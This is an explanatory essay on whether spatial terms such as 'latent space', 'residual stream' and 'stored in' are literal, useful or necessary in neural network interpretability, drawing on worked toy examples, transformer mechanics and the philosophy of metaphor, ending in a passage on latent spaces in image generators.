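# Whether Spatial Metaphors Are Needed to Describe What Happens Inside a Neural Network

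## What a neural network's internal state is

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a long series of multiplications and additions. Partway through, the program holds a list of intermediate numbers for that input. This list is the network's internal state, also called an activation. Nobody chooses these numbers by hand or knows beforehand what they will stand for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how they produce the network's behaviour.

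Interpretability researchers describe neural networks largely in spatial terms. They say that a model has a latent space in which concepts are directions, that information flows through a residual stream and along circuits, and that facts sit in the weights. Some of these terms have mathematical definitions, while others come from engineering or ordinary speech. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that the field needs philosophers as lasting partners in clarifying its concepts, and the spatial ones are good candidates. The question is whether researchers need spatial terms or could report the same findings by describing the numbers plainly.

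### From a token to a prediction

A language model is a network that continues text. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up each token's row in a large table of numbers. The row is a vector, an ordered list of numbers that one can add to another list of the same length or multiply by a single number. The model must also account for word order. Earlier models added a second vector for each token's position in the text, while current ones, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), typically account for position later, when they compare tokens with one another.

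Then come the layers, the stages of the computation in the order in which the program carries them out. ("Layer" is a spatial word too, and so is "forward pass", the name for one complete run from input to output. Both stand for an order in time.)

The main operation in a layer is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying a vector by a matrix produces a new vector. Each number in the new vector is a weighted sum of the old ones, with one row of the matrix supplying the weights. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, −1) turns (3, 4) into (10, −4), because 2×3 + 1×4 = 10 and 0×3 − 1×4 = −4. The entries of these matrices, together with some constants that the layers add, are the network's weights. Training sets them through many small adjustments that improve the network's predictions, and afterwards they stay the same for every input.

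A layer also needs a nonlinearity, a step that no weighted sum can reproduce. A common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, so (10, −4) becomes (10, 0). Without such a step, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because two matrix multiplications in a row always equal one multiplication by some third matrix.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token, and each of its layers has two parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the equations for both. One part, attention, lets one token's vector affect another's. The program multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get three more vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It then computes a score for each token so far by multiplying the current token's query with that token's key, number by number, and summing the products.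 The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. Attention multiplies each token's value vector by that token's share and adds up the results.

The other part is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token's vector alone:

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $h$ is the vector, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity. Attention and the MLP each add their result to the vector they received, so the vector is a running sum.

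After the last layer, the program takes one readout for each token in the vocabulary. A readout is a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. Softmax turns the readouts into probabilities for the next token. Researchers also take their own readouts, at any layer, using weights they have fitted to detect some property of the input. They call such a readout a probe.

A network's weights, which are easy to confuse with its internal states, are stored in a file and don't change with the input. An internal state is specific to one layer and one input, and the program computes it again on each run. *vToken* (2026) gives figures for a 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, which has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each token's vector. A single token therefore produces about 200,000 numbers of internal state, counting its vector once after every layer. The same word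 also gets different numbers in different sentences. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), a philosophy paper, describes a run as starting with an embedding of the word and going on to embeddings of the word as used at one point in a text.

### One pass by hand

Nobody can follow 200,000 numbers by eye, so this example uses a hypothetical network whose state is two numbers, *a* and *b*. The network has two MLP-style layers and no attention, and it outputs "yes" or "no".

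Some input gives the starting vector (*a*, *b*) = (1, 0). The first layer applies ReLU to *a*, multiplies (0, 1) by the result, and adds the product to the state. Since *a* is 1, the state becomes (1, 1). The second layer applies ReLU to *a* + *b* − 1, multiplies (−1, 1) by the result, and adds the product to the state. Since 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the state becomes (0, 2). The readout for "yes" is *b* − *a* = 2, and the readout for "no" is *a* − *b* = −2. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 98% and 2%.

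With the input (0, −1), the same network's first layer adds nothing, because *a* is 0. The second layer computes 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, which ReLU replaces with 0, so it also adds nothing. The readouts are −1 for "yes" and 1 for "no", so "no" gets about 88%. The two runs used the same weights but had different internal states at every stage.

A researcher would probably describe the run that began at (1, 0) in words like those on the right.

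| Arithmetic | The usual spatial words |
|---|---|
| Start with (1, 0). | The input lands at a point in a two-dimensional space, in the "no" region. |
| ReLU(1) = 1. Add (0, 1) and get (1, 1). | The first layer reads from the stream and writes back along the vertical axis. The state moves up to the boundary between "no" and "yes". |
| ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. Add (−1, 1) and get (0, 2). | The second layer pushes the state in the "yes" direction and across the boundary. |
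| 2 − 0 = 2 and 0 − 2 = −2. | The state now lies well inside the "yes" region and contains the answer. The weights store the rule that brought it there. |

The boundary on the right is the set of pairs with *a* equal to *b*, where the two readouts tie. The motion is three pairs of numbers that the program computed one after another.

In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) trained a real transformer of this size. Its vocabulary is the integers from 0 to 10 and a plus sign, and after every plus sign it has to produce the most recent even number. It has one layer, one set of queries, keys and values, and two numbers per token. Over 20,000 training steps, its error rate after plus signs fell from about 90% to near zero.

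Given the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, the right continuation is 6. The query of the last plus sign scores highest with the key of the 6, so attention adds a near copy of the 6's value vector to the plus sign's vector. The rest of the network turns that sum into a high probability for 6. Mahajne and Moldwin show this whole computation first as coloured grids with a cell for each number, and then as dots on a plane. On the plane, even numbers, odd numbers and the plus sign form separate groups, and attention moves the dot for the plus sign into the zone that predicts 6.

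A state made of two numbers can be plotted on a plane without losing any information. To draw a larger state, one must first reduce its list of numbers to two or three, and Mahajne and Moldwin warn that this often loses important information. They also studied only one trained model, so it is an open question how much of its layout a second training run would reproduce.

### Three families of spatial words

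Geometry words, such as space, point, direction, distance and region, describe an internal state as a point and how it lies relative to other points. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that a network's internal state supposedly represents, such as the text being in French. Barez and colleagues even define a feature as "a geometric structure" in the set of possible activations.

Path words, such as stream, channel, circuit, flow, reading and writing, describe the parts of a network and which parts take input from which others. Much of this vocabulary goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also uses it, describing token embeddings as "written into" a shared communication channel that every later component reads from and writes back to.

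The word "path" has a different meaning in each family. In *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, Lange, Kwok and Matelsky (2022) use it for a sequence of points, and they compute the path's lengths and angles. In the worked example, that path is (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2). A circuit path would run from the first layer to the second, because the second layer's sum *a* + *b* − 1 uses the *b* that the first layer raised.

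Container words, such as "stored in", "contains", "inside" and "retrieve", treat information as an object and some part of the network as its box. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a paper on finding and editing facts in transformers, first presents the MLP as the formula given above, without its constants, and then calls it a "key-value store". On one version of that reading, the columns of one matrix are keys and the columns of the other are their values. The reading leaves the formula unchanged but adds the idea of an item that training deposited and that the layer later fetches.

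Writers freely mix these families of description. Within a few sentences, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, calls the residual stream an "information highway", a "shared memory" and a "high-dimensional linear space". Each description needs its own defence, because accepting that the state is a vector does not commit a reader to accepting that information travels along it or is stored there for later retrieval.

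### The one physical location

While the program runs, every number occupies a real place, an address in a chip's memory. Engineers care a good deal about these addresses. Systems that run language models avoid repeating work by keeping the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens in memory, in a store called the KV cache. For the 13-billion-weight LLaMA model, the cache takes about 0.8 megabytes per token, and more than 25 gigabytes for a text of 32,000 tokens.

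*Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) introduced a widely used way of managing the cache. The software divides the cache into blocks, puts each block wherever memory is free, and records its location in a table. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), with four tokens to a block, a text of seven tokens occupies blocks 3 and 7. Its fourth and fifth tokens are next to each other in the text, but three blocks lie between them in the memory pool's numbering, and one of those blocks belongs to someone else's text.

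If the software had picked blocks 2 and 6, attention would have fetched the same numbers in the same order and produced the same output. The table exists to guarantee this. *Does Execution Require Target KV Fidelity?* (2026) describes attention following the table to scattered blocks "while preserving logical token order". Two requests that begin with identical text can even use the same physical blocks, so one address can serve two conversations at once. The survey *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) covers this sharing of blocks.

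*KVGuard* (2026) shows that speed and reliability depend heavily on this bookkeeping. A faulty table that led attention to the wrong block could well change an answer by supplying different numbers. But the weights, states and sums explain why Mahajne and Moldwin's transformer answers 6, and adding the addresses would not improve any prediction about what the network does next. So when researchers call two states close, or place a concept in a certain layer, they are not claiming anything about physical locations on the chip.

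### What the words might be doing

One answer is that the spatial words are exact mathematical terms. The tutorial *Activations as Geometry* (Tsugrii, 2025) asks the reader to picture a vector of 768 numbers as a point in 768-dimensional space, and calls seeing it as a list of values "the wrong frame." "This isn't just a metaphor," Tsugrii writes, because each number gives a location along one axis, and distance, angle and projection carry over from two dimensions to any number of them.

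Berry (2026), in *What is Vector Space?*, objects that the smooth space described in textbooks is an idealisation. The standard training format gives each number 16 bits, enough for two or three decimal digits, so the values a state can take form a coarse grid. The number format is therefore a hardware detail that matters here, unlike the memory address. Berry still uses many spatial images, including islands in an ocean and a thin ribbon in a vacuum, so the dispute is over which space to picture.

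Others use the words as convenient images, usually with cautious wording. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work of deep learning theory, says that the additive form of the transformer makes circuits "easier to discuss" and that components "can be viewed as" reading from and writing to a common vector space. This image is useful because it draws attention to the fact that many components add their results to one sum, which an equation could also express. Such images can become less useful as models change. In *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, Schaerf (2025) argues that the picture of one compact latent space that determines the whole output suits older image generators better than diffusion models, a newer kind in which many layers share the work of representation.

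The strongest answer is that the research could not proceed without spatial metaphors. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, calls geometric structures "the data structures of neural networks" and therefore considers them necessary to understanding those networks. Goodfire's researchers trained a small network to predict pictures of a car in a valley, then fitted a curve to the network's internal states for different positions of the car. When they changed the state step by step along the curve, the predicted car moved smoothly over the hill. When they followed a straight line between two of those states instead, the predicted picture became garbled. A supporter of this answer can add that nobody would have tried the curve without first seeing a shape. *LLMs and Beyond*, an essay for general readers, is just as emphatic that "latent space"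 is the key concept to grasp about today's AI, ahead of statistics, tokens and algorithms.

Each spatial term can be judged separately. Someone could consistently hold that "direction" is exact, "stream" is convenient and "stored in" is misleading. Goodfire's claim of necessity is about structures in the network, so the words for them may or may not be necessary too.

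## When a description is literal, and what "needed" can mean

A description is literal when the thing described meets the speaker's definition, and metaphorical when it plainly fails that definition and the audience has to work out which parts of the comparison hold. In *More about metaphor* (1977), the philosopher Max Black imagines a bright child who hears his father, a scientist, mention a "field of force" and asks who ploughs it. The child doesn't know that in physics a field is a quantity with a value at every point. A field of force meets that definition, so the father's phrase is literal.

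"Latent space" and "residual stream" might be old words with new definitions, like "field of force". They might also be live metaphors, or defined terms with a metaphor still attached. A reader can check a definition against the network, but someone has to settle what a metaphor means before anyone can check it.

### Whether a metaphor has a second meaning

The logical positivists counted a claim as meaningful only if some observation could bear on it. According to Reimer and Camp, in *Metaphor*, they concluded that metaphor merely arouses feelings and images. Black disagreed. On his "interaction view", someone who calls a man a wolf gets the audience to apply common beliefs about wolves to him, such as that they are fierce and always hunting. These beliefs make some of the man's traits stand out and hide others. Black thought that the audience gains an insight this way, and that a literal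 paraphrase loses some of the insight's content as well as its charm.

Davidson (1978), in *What Metaphors Mean*, accepted most of this as an account of what metaphors do to people, but rejected the idea that they have a special content. He argued that a metaphor means only what its words literally mean, which is usually false. It makes people notice things, as a picture or a bump on the head might. He asked why, if metaphors had a special content, even a clever writer couldn't state it as precisely as anyone wanted. He also argued that if a metaphor had a hidden meaning, it should keep that meaning after it became a dead metaphor. But "He was burned up," which once made people picture smoke coming out of a man's ears, now means only that he was very angry.

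Black (1979) replied that even if Davidson was wrong, his attack should prompt more thought about the unsolved problem of how metaphors work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphor* entry describes two other families of theory. In one, the speaker means something that the words do not, and in the other, a metaphor is a simile with the "like" left out.

A researcher can leave most of this unsettled, because both views require someone to state the claim in plain sentences. The same entry quotes the philosopher Stanley Cavell's paraphrase of "Juliet is the sun": she is the warmth of Romeo's world, his day begins with her, and so on. The "and so on" is fine in poetry, but if "the model moves through a space of meanings" has an endless list of implications, no experiment could show that it is wrong. If Black is right, the researcher has to say which of the implied statements are part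 of the claim. If Davidson is right, the researcher has claimed only a falsehood until those statements are written down. On Black's view, readers may also learn less from the plain sentences than from the metaphor.

### What a scientist can get from a metaphor

The philosopher Mary Hesse divided an analogy into three parts. When gas molecules are compared with billiard balls, the positive analogy consists of the properties they share, such as moving and colliding. The negative analogy consists of the properties they don't share, such as the balls' colours. The neutral analogy consists of the properties nobody has checked yet, and Hesse considered it a main reason to use models. CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models* quotes her explanation that scientists know more about the analogy than about the new subject, so they can extend the analogy and see whether the theory extends with it.

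For internal states and places on a map, the positive analogy includes addition, since two steps on a map combine into one and so do two vectors. The negative analogy includes travel, since no state of a network moves across the space between two others. The neutral analogy once included whether the values halfway between two meaningful states are also meaningful. Goodfire's car experiment showed that, in one small network, they are meaningful along the fitted curve but not along a straight line. The spatial picture was useful there because someone tested what it suggested. A writer who counts a neutral item as positive without checking can mislead readers.

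The philosopher Richard Boyd distinguished metaphors that help teach a theory from metaphors that are part of the theory. The picture of the atom as a tiny solar system is a teaching metaphor, because physicists can state atomic theory without it. He called the second kind theory-constitutive. For example, psychologists who said the mind encodes and retrieves information had borrowed those terms from computing, and at the time they had no other way to state their theories. Boyd (1979), in *Metaphor and theory change*, argued that such metaphors help develop theories even in fairly mature sciences, because they let scientists fit their language to causes they do not yet fully understand. Cummiskey (2010), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, built on Boyd to explain how a theoretical term can fail to refer to anything. A word like "feature" could fail in this way, and researchers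 may use it for years before they know whether networks have anything that fits it.

Interpretability is an odd case for Boyd's distinction. The psychologists had no full description of the brain, while an interpretability researcher with access to a model has every weight and every equation. So no metaphor is standing in for missing facts about the arithmetic. But researchers lack a good way to say which patterns in the arithmetic matter, and a theory-constitutive metaphor could still help with that. The philosopher Haack holds that metaphor is useful to science in general but not essential to it.

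### When a metaphor becomes an ordinary word

The psychologists Brian Bowdle and Dedre Gentner proposed that a metaphor has a career. People understand a new metaphor by comparing the two things and looking for what they share. After enough repetition, the borrowed word acquires a general meaning of its own, and people apply that meaning directly. Davidson made a related point about the word "mouth", which made hearers notice a likeness between a bottle's opening and an animal's mouth when it was still a metaphor. Bottles now literally have mouths, and hearers no longer notice the likeness.

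The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that such worn-down expressions still shape how people think. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026), an essay on metaphors for generative AI, makes the same claim about everyday phrases such as "spending time" and "attacking an argument". One pattern Lakoff and Johnson describe is the container schema, which has an inside, an outside and a boundary. Its logic lets people infer that if a coin is in a purse and the purse is in a drawer, the coin is in the drawer. People who say that someone is "in trouble" may reason about getting "out" of it without picturing a box.

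Davidson's claim that bottles literally have mouths is compatible with Lakoff and Johnson's claim that container metaphors shape how people reason. A word can have a good technical definition and still lead people to conclusions that the definition does not support, so showing that a spatial term is literal would not show that it is harmless.

### The argument that "space" is literal

The case for treating "space" as a literal term runs as follows:

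1. A vector space is any set whose members obey certain axioms for addition and scaling.
2. A network's internal states obey those axioms.
3. So the internal states form a vector space, and the word "space" is literal here.

The axioms concern a set in which one can add any two members, and multiply any member by any real number, without ever leaving the set. For all members *u*, *v* and *w*, and all numbers *a* and *b*, these rules must hold:

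| Rule | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Order does not matter in a sum. | *u* + *v* = *v* + *u* |
| Grouping does not matter in a sum. | (*u* + *v*) + *w* = *u* + (*v* + *w*) |
| Some member, 0, changes nothing when added. | *v* + 0 = *v* |
| Every member has an opposite. | *v* + (−*v*) = 0 |
| Scaling twice equals scaling once by the product. | *a*(*bv*) = (*ab*)*v* |
| Scaling by 1 changes nothing. | 1*v* = *v* |
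| Scaling a sum equals summing the scaled members. | *a*(*u* + *v*) = *au* + *av* |
| Scaling by a sum equals summing the scalings. | (*a* + *b*)*v* = *av* + *bv* |

None of the eight rules that define a vector space involves length, place or physical space. Polynomials of degree two or less obey all eight. For example, adding 3*x*² + 1 to *x*² − *x* gives 4*x*² − *x* + 1, another polynomial of the same kind. Monthly changes in the balances of three bank accounts also obey the rules, if we ignore rounding to whole pennies. Someone who adds up those changes is working in a vector space, even though they don't feel that they are moving through one.

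The definition in the first line is therefore safe, since mathematicians use the term this way. The claim that internal states obey the axioms needs more care. After a ReLU, a layer holds no negative numbers. It can hold (1, 0) but not its opposite, (−1, 0), so the set of states it can produce breaks the fourth rule. Another problem arises if the length of the input is limited, because a fixed vocabulary then allows only finitely many texts and therefore finitely many states, while a vector space over the real numbers has either one member or infinitely many.

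A more careful version avoids both objections. The set of all lists of 5,120 real numbers is a vector space, and every state of a network with vectors of that length belongs to it. The states the network actually produces are a subset, which need not be a vector space itself.

Membership also doesn't guarantee that a sum of two states is meaningful in the network's computation, because the axioms permit the addition without determining what later layers will do with the result. In the two-number network from the previous section, the input (1, 0) ended at (0, 2), and the input (0, −1) ended where it began. The sum of these final states is (0, 1), which reads out as "yes". But if one adds the inputs first and runs the network on (1, −1), the first layer gives (1, 0), the second layer adds nothing, and the answer is "no".

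An untrained network with random weights also has states in the same vector space, so "its states are vectors" cannot be a discovery about what training produced. Researchers who report a structure inside a network mean something more, and they can disagree about whether that structure is found or constructed. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, sorted five influential papers by which view they took. Three were classified as treating structures as human constructs, and none as treating them as existing independently in nature. One person did all the classifying, on papers picked partly for being accessible, so the count is weak evidence about the field. Whether structure is found or constructed is still a good question, and the vector space axioms do not settle it.

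### Rounded numbers

Computers store rounded numbers, and rounded numbers do not obey the rules in the table. The 16-bit training format that Berry describes, bfloat16, has one bit for the sign, eight for the range and seven for the precision. Between 256 and 512, this format can represent only even whole numbers, so the exact sum of 256 and 1 is not available. The computer has to choose between 256 and 258, and under the usual rule for ties it chooses 256. Two sums with the same three numbers then come out differently:

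$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258$$

Adding these numbers can give different results depending on how they are grouped. Exact addition would fix this, but 256 + 1 would then give a number outside the set. Using more bits only moves the same problem to larger numbers, such as 16,777,216 in the common 32-bit format.

The natural reply is that "vector space" is an idealisation here rather than a metaphor. An idealisation describes a thing as a simpler version of itself, usually with some idea of the error. Physicists, for example, treat a smooth slope as frictionless and know roughly how far off the answer will be. In the example above, the error is 2 in 258, less than one per cent, and using more bits reduces it. A metaphor has no comparable error to reduce, since making a bottle more precisely would not make its "mouth" any more like an animal's.

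Berry also raises a harder objection. Rounding adds noise, which Berry argues helps training because it stops a network from memorising its examples and pushes it towards general patterns. The same noise supposedly blurs fine distinctions, such as the one between "solidarity" and "compliance", though Berry calls the evidence for this suggestive and no measurement supports the example. If Berry is right, the smooth space described in textbooks leaves out part of the reason networks behave as they do. Even so, the objection calls for a better idealisation, which can still be spatial, just as a physicist can add friction to the equations for motion on a slope and still describe the slope.

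So the literalist argument succeeds in a limited form. Internal states are members of a vector space, to within rounding, which makes "vector", "add" and "scale" literal. It does not yet make "near", "region", "path" or "inside" literal. Distance and angle, for instance, need a further definition that the eight rules don't supply. Tsugrii's remark that the geometry "isn't just a metaphor" may be true of each of these words, but someone has to show it for each one.

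### Whether mathematics itself rests on metaphor

Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez would reject the idea that a mathematical definition can be free of spatial metaphor. In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), they argue that people build mathematics out of bodily experience. In their view, arithmetic starts from collecting objects and walking along a path, and people understand numbers as points on a line and sets as containers with their members inside. The phrase "a set whose members obey the axioms" would then rely on the container metaphor, and the literalist would have replaced an obvious spatial metaphor with one that people usually don't notice.

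Mathematicians who reviewed the book often respected its account of how people come to understand mathematical ideas, but many resisted its philosophical conclusion. They objected that a theorem keeps its meaning when the pictures around it change, and that one person may use several pictures for one definition. A student can think of a vector as an arrow one day and as a column in a spreadsheet the next, and the same proof works both times, so the proof doesn't depend on the arrow.

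Lakoff and Núñez could reply that a proof is only marks on paper until someone understands it, and that people use metaphors to understand it. This may well be true, but it would apply equally to 3 + 4 = 7, which people don't ordinarily consider figurative. If all mathematics is metaphorical, the word "metaphorical" doesn't distinguish "vector space" from "weighted sum", and we still have to ask what the spatial terms add to the arithmetic in a neural network. The book is mainly relevant to whether people can understand mathematics without spatial thinking, and less to whether they can state a result without it.

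### Four ways to need a word

Someone who says that interpretability needs spatial words might mean that researchers need them to state the facts. This is the most demanding sense of "needed", and it requires a true finding about some network that nobody could express using numbers, sums and comparisons, however long the sentence.

Or the person might mean that researchers need the words to make predictions. In that sense, a spatial description is needed if it leads to correct expectations about cases nobody has examined, and the best plain description doesn't. Likeness alone is poor support for a prediction. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), a researcher's blog post, defends metaphors as aids to intuition in teaching and research, but is skeptical of articles which claim that AI will certainly cause something because it is "just like" something else. The claim that two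 states will behave alike because they are "close" is just as poorly supported until someone tests it.

Whether a spatial metaphor is needed for discovery is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* entry quotes the chemist Joseph Priestley, who thought that analogy had helped with every discovery not made by accident, and adds that he may have overstated the case. The entry distinguishes using analogy to suggest ideas from using it to justify them. Goodfire's fitted curve is a fair example of a spatial picture that suggested an experiment. To show that the researchers needed the picture, we would have to know that nobody could have thought of the same experiment another way, such as by noticing that the states changed smoothly with the car's position. We can't rerun history to check, so it is much easier to show that a picture was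 useful than that it was needed.

Finally, people may need the words in order to understand. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of electric current, which people often reason about as if it were flowing water. An engineer can calculate a current without thinking of water, but a beginner may need the comparison to understand it. To test whether readers need a spatial explanation, researchers can give it to one group and a plain explanation to another, then see which group answers more new questions correctly. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* makes a similar distinction between three functions of analogy, which are to convey an idea, to suggest a new property and to support the belief that the property is there. An image can convey an idea very well and still give no support for such a belief.

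A metaphor that helps people understand one thing may mislead them about another. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed the metaphors of AI in a 2024 essay in *Science*. A commentary from the National Education Policy Center takes from it a call to resist sloppy talk and choose metaphors that present AI as computation that simulates particular tasks. *The Mirror and the Black Box* cites the essay to support a similar concern, that calling a system a tool or an oracle affects whether people trust it too much or use it too little. Both concerns are about names for whole systems and about the general public. Words for the inside of a network might mislead specialists in the same way, but showing this would require separate evidence.

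### Three tests

The tests that follow are working criteria for judging one spatial term at a time, and they are not standard in the literature. A single sentence about the two-number network can illustrate them. After the second layer, the network's state was (0, 2), and a researcher might have said that the state "lies well inside the 'yes' region".

The **restatement test** is to try replacing the sentence with one that has no spatial words and the same consequences. Two sentences have the same consequences if the same predictions follow from both, including predictions about what happens when a researcher alters the state. Here one can easily write that the readout for "yes" exceeds the readout for "no" by 4, which is also more exact than "well inside" because it includes an amount. Replacing a spatial word with a technical synonym counts only if the synonym's definition has no spatial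 words. Whether a restatement always exists and whether a person could use it are separate questions.

A spatial statement passes the **invariance test** if it stays true under every change of coordinates that leaves the outputs the same. Suppose a programmer rewrites the network to hold ten times *a* in place of *a*, and adjusts the weights to compensate. "Yes" still wins by 4, so "in the 'yes' region" passes. But "well inside" may fail if it means a long way from the boundary, because the distance from the state to the boundary changes from about 1.4 to about 2.0. A statement that fails this test may still be useful, but it partly describes how someone chose to write the numbers down.

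The **inference test** checks whether the conclusions people would draw from the image are true of the network. A reader would conclude from "the state lies in the 'yes' region" that the network is going to answer "yes". This is correct after the last layer but not before the first, even though the sentence has the same form and definition in both places. The run began at (1, 0), in the "no" region, and still ended in "yes", because two layers of arithmetic were yet to come.

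An image should not fail this last test because of details that nobody would apply to the thing being described. John Barnden, in Barnden and Gargett's *Proceedings of the AISB 2015 Symposium on Computing and Philosophy*, discusses a newspaper sentence about managers who got cricks in their necks from talking up to their superiors and down to their subordinates. Readers gather that these conversations were annoying and hard to keep up, but not that the managers had sore muscles. The test should cover only the conclusions that writers on neural networks actually draw, or that their readers demonstrably draw.

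## Latent space

"Latent" had a clear meaning in statistics before neural network researchers adopted it. A latent variable is an unmeasured variable that would help explain the measurements people have. For example, pupils who do well in algebra tend to do well in geometry too, and a statistician might explain this by supposing that pupils have a general mathematical ability, a latent variable that no exam measures directly.

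A network's internal state is not latent in the sense of being unobservable, because the program computes every number in it and a researcher can print them all. *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (Schaerf, 2024) contrasts latent space with the observable space of statistics and describes latent space as "not directly inspectable", which is often true only of what the numbers represent.

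### An autoencoder with three numbers in the middle

The statistical meaning fits best in an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a layer too small to hold a copy. This layer is called the bottleneck, the part of the network before it is the encoder, and the part after it is the decoder. The numbers in the bottleneck, often called the code, resemble latent variables because they don't appear in the data, yet the decoder can rebuild most of the data from them.

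A toy autoencoder compresses pictures made of two rows of three pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 9. In all the training pictures, the two rows match. The encoder averages each column, and the decoder copies each average into both pixels of its column. If both rows are (9, 2, 5), the code is (9, 2, 5) and the decoder rebuilds the picture exactly. If the rows are (9, 2, 5) and (1, 2, 5), the code is (5, 2, 5), and the decoder gets two pixels wrong. A real autoencoder learns its rules from examples, but it also loses details that weren't needed to rebuild its training pictures.

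This layer, like any layer with three numbers, takes values in a vector space, the set of all lists of three numbers. People who speak of latent space usually add that nearby values mean similar things. That claim also holds here, since (9, 2, 5) and (9, 3, 5) decode to pictures that look almost the same.

Suppose a programmer adds a step after the encoder that swaps 2s and 8s, and a step before the decoder that swaps them back. The network reproduces every picture as before, and the bottleneck still holds three numbers. But the code (9, 8, 5) now stands for a picture with a dark middle column, while its neighbour (9, 7, 5) stands for one with a bright middle column. The bare claim is still true, but the added claim is now false. Training that rewards only accurate copying does not penalize such a code.

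Variational autoencoders do have a reason. During training, the program adds random noise to the code before the decoder uses it. If the noise turned the 8 into a 7, the decoder would produce a bright column where it should have produced a dark one, and training would penalise the error. Over time this favours codes whose neighbours decode to similar pictures. So nearness of meaning, where a network has it, is a result of how people trained that network, and researchers have to check for it. (They also have to choose a measure of distance.)

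### The same claim in three image models

*Ethology of Latent Spaces* (Boisnard, 2026) makes the same distinction between a "mathematical" latent space, which has only vectors and angles, and a "semantic" one, in which people read closeness as similarity of meaning. Boisnard compared three models that turn both pictures and phrases into vectors, with similar vectors for a picture and its caption. To score 301 artworks for brightness, he subtracted the vector for a phrase about darkness from the vector for a phrase about bright light, and measured how closely each artwork's vector aligned with the difference.

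OpenAI's CLIP model put 97.7% of the artworks on the bright side, and Google's SigLIP put 77.2%. On a similar scale for politics, SigLIP rated 59.4% of the artworks as politically engaged, while a version of CLIP trained on open data rated 4% that way. Part of these gaps may only reflect where each model's scores are centred, since a small shift in every score could move many artworks across the cutoff.

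The rankings are better evidence, because a uniform shift doesn't affect them. OpenAI's model ranked Joseph Kosuth's neon works among the brightest, although the photographs show them against black and contain few bright pixels. Boisnard attributes this to captions with the word "neon", which had linked these works to the idea of light. SigLIP, by contrast, ranked paintings by Rembrandt, La Tour and Vermeer as the darkest. All three models represent pictures as vectors, but no one could have predicted from that alone which pictures a model would treat as alike.

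### What media theorists assume

In a 2025 essay on latent spaces in image generators, Schaerf explains that "latent space" strictly refers to the bottleneck of a network, though people now use it for any layer. In that broad sense, a LLaMA model has a latent space after every layer. None of these is a bottleneck, because each token's vector keeps the same number of dimensions throughout.

The term "latent space" still suggests compression, even when it no longer refers to a narrow layer. *Latent-surrealism* (2026) defines the latent space of AI models in general as the space where a trained model encodes "its compressed representation of the world". *Latent spaces in artistic research* combines hidden variables, autoencoders and the idea of meaning as proximity. In *Latent spaces*, Yee-King calls latent spaces "machine-learnt maps" on which an artist can look for interesting places and then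 generate new works between them.

Kuo and Lee (2024), in *A Questionnaire on Art and Machine Learning*, asked artists and scholars about AI's effect on art. One of them, the media theorist Antonio Somaini, described latent space as a multidimensional and unimaginable space. In his account, training turns huge numbers of images and texts into vectors, compresses them, and positions them according to how often they occur together. Schaerf argues that this definition, which recurs across media theory with small changes, assumes four properties:

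- **Density:** any point from the space's distribution gives a sensible picture, meaning one that resembles the training pictures.
- **Smoothness:** a small change to a point gives a slightly different and still sensible picture.
- **Organisation:** points are as similar as people would judge their pictures to be, and a point between two others gives a mixture of their pictures.
- **Relevance:** a change in this space makes a notable difference to the picture.

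Older image generators largely have these properties. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network turns a random vector into a picture while another tries to tell such pictures from real ones. Because training draws vectors at random and penalises unconvincing pictures, nearly every vector has to give a plausible one. The generator also computes the whole picture from that vector and a little added noise, so the vector is highly relevant.

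Showing that a latent space is organised requires separate evidence. In the 2024 essay, Schaerf reports that StyleGAN, a well-known GAN, represents colours as similar when people see them as similar, and that diffusion models do not. The essay also describes a method for finding a vector that makes almost any picture bluer when added to the picture's code. Results like these gave artists good reason to treat a GAN's codes as a map. In a popular technique called the latent space walk, artists change a code little by little and turn the resulting pictures into a video.

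### Looking for the latent space of a diffusion model

A diffusion model starts from random noise and makes a picture over many steps. At each step a network predicts how much noise to subtract, guided by vectors that a separate language model computed from the prompt. Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands at the end. Schaerf checks whether the noise, the text vectors or the compressed picture could serve as the latent space:

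| Candidate | Density | Smoothness | Organisation | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | Yes | Partly | No | Partly, since it affects only the composition |
| Text vectors | Mostly | Mostly | No | Strong overall, but absent for the end-of-sentence vector |
| Compressed picture | No | No | No | "purely arbitrary" |

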